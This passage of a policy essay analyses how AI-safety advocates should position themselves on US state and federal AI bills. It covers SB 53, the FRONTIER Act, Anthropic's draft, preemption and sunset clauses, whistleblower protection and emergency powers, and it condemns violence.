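The experiments on radical flanks fit this case poorly because the suspect was an individual, not one of the movement's groups. PauseAI, which had been the radical end of the movement, suddenly needed the public to see it as moderate. Simpson and colleagues expect the contrast between moderates and radicals to be stronger when moderates openly distance themselves, and to weaken or reverse when opponents convince people that the two are linked. A headline linked PauseAI to the suspect on the basis of 34 chat messages. PauseAI's quick, detailed reply was probably its best option.

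The attack also complicates the argument for candour. Altman's sentence mentions rhetoric alongside firebombs, and others may treat any talk of extinction as incitement. But company heads, including Altman, signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause extinction, so the warning can't be improper in itself. Advocates can describe the danger plainly and say just as plainly that violence is wrong. Violence would not stop development either, since a company can replace its chief executive and its rivals would carry on.

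PauseAI argued that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act, which is plausible but untested here. The December warning also shows the limits of moderation, since a group can rebuke or ban someone without learning what he will do next.

There is little sign that the attack set back AI legislation. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft eight weeks later, and politicians' interest grew over the summer. But the incidents involving OpenAI's agents were so much bigger that they would have hidden any moderate effect of the attack. If someone had died, the consequences might have been very different, including police measures against peaceful groups.

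### Groups that share a funder

Some advocates want to divide the work, with hard-line groups changing what people consider possible while moderate ones negotiate. This already happens to some extent. MIRI chose to be blunt partly because so many others were being diplomatic. According to a commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one person who works on policy thought that groups with different beliefs should argue for different laws, and so wanted a new group not to coordinate its message with theirs. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that radicals and moderates can both gain by stressing the same grievances.

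A planned split between radical and moderate groups is less likely to work if they share donors. Suppose one foundation funds both a group that demands a halt and a group that offers legislators a milder bill as the sensible alternative. If a journalist publishes the grants, legislators may suspect that the disagreement was staged. The moderate group would then seem less independent and less trustworthy as a negotiator, and opponents could use the grant records to link it to whatever the radicals did next.

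Donors also tend to prefer moderate groups. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that in the American civil rights movement, pressure from more radical groups led white donors to give more to moderate ones. In AI safety, Alfour complains that potential funders kept asking why ControlAI did not do something less controversial. Landau-Taylor estimates that Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million to small AI policy groups in 2024 alone. That is roughly 25 times what PauseAI reports spending over three years. If a few donors supply most of the money, they can shut down the more radical groups without meaning to, by backing the projects that are easiest to defend.

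A division of work between hard-line and moderate groups is more likely to last if nobody has to plan it. MIRI, ControlAI and ARI disagree about what would prevent a catastrophe, so they can oppose one another in public without pretending. They don't need a common message, and a moderate group can truthfully tell a legislator that it doesn't control the others. Donors who support both kinds of group can help by publishing their grants and committing money for several years, so that a hard-line group doesn't lose its funding the first time it embarrasses a moderate one.

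## Which terms to demand and when to refuse

When a legislator asks about a particular bill, both hard-line and moderate groups have to decide their position. They can give answers other than yes or no, and sponsors and allies draw different conclusions from each answer.

### Degrees of support

Open support helps a sponsor most, because it shows undecided colleagues that people worried about catastrophe back the bill. But a sponsor who already has a group's endorsement has little reason to keep changing the text to please the group, and the text can get worse, as New York's RAISE Act did after advocates endorsed it. An endorsement is safer if it names the version of the bill and the clauses it depends on. It can also include reservations. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as The Decoder reported. This left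 the company free to seek a federal replacement later.

A group can tell a bill's sponsors which amendments would win its support, as Bullock did with the June 2026 draft. This works only if both sides can tell whether the sponsors have made the changes, and if the group then supports the amended bill. Publishing the conditions lets outsiders check too. In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026). When Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October, critics could compare it with that position.

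A group can also list the same conditions but oppose the bill unless sponsors meet them. If nobody amends the bill, a group that offered conditional support only withholds its endorsement, while a group that declared conditional opposition counts as an opponent. Conditional opposition is the more accurate position on a bill that would do net harm as written.

Neutrality suits a group that thinks a bill is harmless but too weak to be worth its time. A sponsor who expected opposition may value neutrality almost as much as support. Allies fighting the bill may feel deserted, especially if they were counting on the group's lawyers or contacts in Congress.

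Tone matters too, as opponents' responses to the June draft show. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner that his side appreciated a bipartisan attempt to take the issue seriously, but wanted states to keep leading. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A sponsor can tell from both statements what to fix. By contrast, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft couldn't even be a basis for dialogue, although the sponsors had asked for comments. A reply like that gives a sponsor little reason to offer amendments.

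Groups should settle their terms early, because Congress can move suddenly after months of delay. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said the pieces of the original draft could become a single bill ready for a floor vote in December. A group that had not yet agreed on its terms might have had only days to do so.

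### Clauses that leave room for stronger laws

The floor preemption in Trahan's November outline is harder to draft than it sounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required incident reports within 48 hours instead of 72, but from fewer companies, a judge could call that law stricter or weaker. Federal medical privacy rules, which also spare stricter state laws, reduce this problem by defining "more stringent" in detail. An AI bill could reduce it by comparing laws one duty at a time.

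A floor is politically harder to win because it denies companies the single rulebook they wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's assumptions, but the estimate still suggests how hard the industry will fight for a ceiling.

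California can spare companies duplicate paperwork without giving up its powers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. It must stop doing so if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Congress could point to this clause when companies complain about reporting the same incident several times, though it works only in states that adopt it.

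If advocates have to accept a ceiling, they can ask for an expiry date, which supporters of preemption have themselves offered. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, the same period as in the June draft.

But the federal safety rules in that draft would have expired too. Companies had a year to publish their safety plans, so under the U.S. House of Representatives' text the duty to follow a published plan might have lasted only two years. When safety rules have an expiry date, opponents can get rid of them without passing a repeal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Advocates should therefore ask for an expiry date only on the override. Companies that wanted to keep it would have to return to Congress, where advocates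 could ask for stronger rules in exchange. For someone who expects dangerous AI within three years, the override may still expire too late to matter.

A severability clause, like the ordinary one in SB 53, keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. In a bill that overrides state laws, such a clause could leave the override standing after a court had removed the federal duties that justified it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because that part probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. AI companies could bring a similar case against a duty to publish safety plans. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has no provision for what would happen to the override if they won.

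Advocates can ask for a clause that ends the override of state laws if a court strikes down the matching federal duty. Congress has planned for a defeat in court before. A 1985 deficit-reduction law included a backup procedure, which took over when the Supreme Court struck down the main one in 1986. The proposed clause would discourage companies from suing, since a victory could bring back several state laws at once. But the state laws use much of the same wording as the federal duty, so the argument that defeated it might defeat them too.

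A group that could win only one change to the July bill's ceiling should probably ask for state duties to continue until the federal ones begin. This would close the gap that ARI and AVERI complained about, and companies would still get their national standard a year or two later.

### Clauses that let officials tighten the rules

A mandatory review makes officials say whether a law still works. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers. Legislators may ignore these recommendations, which aren't binding, or use the next report as a reason to wait. The June federal draft would also have required officials to tell Congress every year which legal powers they lacked. The FRONTIER Act dropped this requirement, which would have cost companies nothing and given advocates useful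 evidence.

Reviews are stronger when their recommendations take effect automatically. Under a 1990 law, once the president approved a commission's list of military bases to close, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. An AI law could let a review board's new definitions take effect in the same way. But a board appointed by people hostile to regulation could loosen the definitions just as easily.

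Rulemaking power lets an agency fill in details without a new statute. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department write any rules necessary to carry out the transparency duties, including minimum quality standards for safety plans. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking power in the July bill "narrow", but an official would still have to set minimum contents for safety plans within 180 days and review them every year.

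An unsympathetic official could use the power to set very low minimums, and a federal ceiling would prevent states from setting higher ones. The official might also miss the deadline. In 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned companies from burying the waste if the agency was late. An AI law could likewise set strict default requirements that apply until officials write better ones.

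Thresholds need adjusting because training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10^25. The later model would fall outside both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Officials could not lower the federal threshold to cover it, even though the bill directs them to take more efficient methods into account.

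The EU's AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can change the Act's computing threshold, and can apply the strictest rules to a model below it if the model is capable enough. This makes it harder for a small company to know its duties in advance, and an official could use the power to punish a company or favour its rival. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

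Spending and revenue thresholds leave gaps too. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety plan only from developers that pass both its revenue and its spending tests, so a company that had raised billions from investors but had no product would not need one. Anthropic's June framework would cover a company that met either test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Replacing "and" with "or" in the bill would be an easy amendment to explain.

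### Auditors, whistleblowers and emergency orders

Licensing assessors is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft requires only registration. According to Zvi, Anthropic lobbyist Anthony Cimino said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

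Licensing takes time, and it lets the government decide who may inspect the companies. Both federal texts would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without this protection, because one claim could bankrupt them. But an auditor who can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, so advocates who accept this protection should insist that officials can revoke licences quickly.

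Whistleblower protection is useful because it doesn't depend on an active regulator. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

The June federal draft covered more people but fewer disclosures. It would have protected contractors and other employees, with reinstatement and double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but only when they reported violations of federal law. Bullock prefers Republican senator Chuck Grassley's separate bill, which would also cover reports of serious dangers that break no law. The July bill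 lets anyone report an incident confidentially but does not protect the jobs of employees who do. California's protections would probably survive the July bill, because its override covers what developers disclose, not how they treat their staff.

Companies fear that broad whistleblower protection will help people leak trade secrets or security details. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports to officials and to managers who can investigate. Advocates can reasonably accept this restriction.

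Emergency powers have the most serious drawback, because a government could abuse them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model on a preliminary judgement. Courts could review that provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed, which might take weeks. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed an order could face up to ten years in prison. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticising the president could threaten an order just before a major release.

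The bill gives companies some protection. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and, if the company asked for a hearing, hold it and decide within 30 days. The Secretary would also have to prove that the evidence supported the order, and could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval before an order takes effect, which protects companies better but could be too slow. Advocates could propose that an order take effect at once and lapse after ten days unless a judge upholds it. An official could still do some damage in ten days, but much less than in 45.

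### Compromises to refuse outright

Some compromises may be so bad that they are wrong even when the alternative is worse. The philosopher Avishai Margalit tried to define these in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He generally favoured compromise, and thought that peace often justifies giving up some justice. But he held that people must never agree to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, whatever the consequences of refusing. He meant a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human. His examples include the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler and the compromise over slavery in the US Constitution.

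Taken literally, this test rules out none of the AI bills discussed here, because a law about safety plans does not subject anyone to cruelty or humiliation. It would rule out a deal in which Congress offered strong safety rules in return for letting the government use AI to persecute a minority. Advocates should refuse that deal even if they thought the rules would work.

Margalit condemned agreements that establish or maintain an evil. AI companies would have continued their work without SB 53, so endorsing it did not make advocates responsible for the danger from AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could argue that a weak law is rotten too, because extinction is worse than humiliation. That argument is stronger against a law that takes away a means of stopping the danger.

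One version of the test for AI would be to refuse any law that removes a government's power to prevent a catastrophe, provides no comparable power, and lasts longer than the time an advocate thinks is left. For people with short timelines, the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 fits this description because it came without federal safety rules. Anthropic's draft also fits it if Nathan Calvin is right that states could no longer suspend a dangerous model and that federal officials would find it very hard to do so. But if Cimino is right that other national security powers would remain, the draft is only a bad bargain, which its sponsors could improve.

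Unlike Margalit's test, this one depends on a forecast and on a reading of legal text, so reasonable people will sometimes apply it differently. A deal is easier to judge if it requires a group to stop warning about extinction or to tell the public that a weak law will keep them safe. Advocates should refuse such a deal whatever the law contains, because their silence or reassurance would give legislators less reason to strengthen the law later.

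### Six questions to ask about a bill

Most bills are far from rotten, and advocates have to weigh them. The table applies six questions to SB 53 as Governor Newsom received it in September 2025 and to the three federal texts of 2026. The entries for Anthropic's draft use the terms reported in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Bullock's comments on it.

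| Question | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the likely alternative? | No frontier AI law in California for at least a year | State laws and improvised federal orders | State laws, and perhaps a federal bill with a floor in 2027 | State laws, or a stronger federal bill |
| Will the law bind in time? | Yes, about three months after signing | Plans and audits after a year; safety duties lapse after three | Plans after a year; first licensed assessment perhaps after two | Outside reviews have to wait for Commerce to register evaluators |
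| What does it remove? | New local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | State laws on AI development, for three years | State laws on three topics, with no end date; other federal emergency powers over models | State rules on similar topics; other federal agencies' power to halt a model |
| Can officials tighten it without new legislation? | Hardly | Yes, through broad rules | Partly, but the computing threshold can only rise | Hardly |
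| Who enforces it? | California's attorney general | Federal and willing state attorneys general | The same, plus the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Commerce, which needs a judge to halt a model |
| What must supporters say or stop saying? | Nothing they don't believe | That states should stop regulating AI development for three years | That states should give way on three topics indefinitely | That a judge should halt a model only if catastrophe is imminent |

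Given these answers, SB 53 deserved open support, even from people who thought it would do little. It removed almost nothing, and supporters could say openly how weak it was. The June draft had better federal rules but would have taken too much authority from the states, so it was reasonable to oppose it unless the sponsors narrowed the override. The FRONTIER Act is a good candidate for support if amended. Advocates have the least reason to support Anthropic's draft, because a stronger bill was already before Congress.

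Some of these answers have changed since July. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce it if they opted in, and in November Democrats won those offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Enforcement may therefore depend less on the Trump administration than it seemed to then. The likely alternative is also less certain. In addition to Trahan's rewrite, there is now a bill on catastrophic risks drafted by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International.

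### Where two informed advocates would still differ

Bullock and Calvin both read Anthropic's draft closely. Zvi quotes Calvin as writing that "Charlie's analysis is right but he is nicer than I am". Bullock and Calvin differed mostly over what the draft would remove, because Bullock compared it mainly with the FRONTIER Act and Calvin with existing law.

Two advocates who agree on every clause of the FRONTIER Act could still disagree about whether to accept it, only because they expect different alternatives if it is rejected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both rate the July text as 1 point better than current state law and a version with a floor as 3 points better. If rejecting the July text is the only way to get the floor, rejection is right when the chance of getting the floor in time is above one in three. An advocate who expects President Trump to veto any bill with a floor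 might put that chance at 15% and accept the July text. Another who expects Democrats to attach the floor to a spending bill that he has to sign might put it at 50% and refuse.

Advocates could also disagree because of their timelines, since state duties would end before federal ones begin. An advocate who expects dangerous AI in 2028 might refuse the July text even with no chance of a better bill, while one who expects it in 2032 could reasonably accept it. If sponsors closed the gap, both could support the bill.
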